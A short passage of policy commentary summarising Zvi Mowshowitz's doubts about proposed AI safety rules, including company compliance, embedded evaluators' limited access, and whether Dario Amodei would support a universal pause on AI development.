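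Mowshowitz also doubts that the proposed rules would bind a company that wanted to evade them. Companies already write risk reports and test their models, and a careless developer could satisfy a legal requirement to do so without changing anything important. He says that Anthropic itself has written one safety document for California's law and kept another as its real policy. The embedded evaluators could help, and OpenAI has followed Anthropic in promising to admit them. But he finds that neither company has given them the same full access as an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect and supervising visitors is expensive.

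Amodei could reply that a partial check is better than none, and that his law would let regulators block a model instead of only reading about it. Mowshowitz would still like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country and company took part. Amodei's objection that authoritarian states would get ahead would not apply in that case, so he would have to rely on his other two objections, that AI's benefits are too great to forgo and that developers can build it safely.
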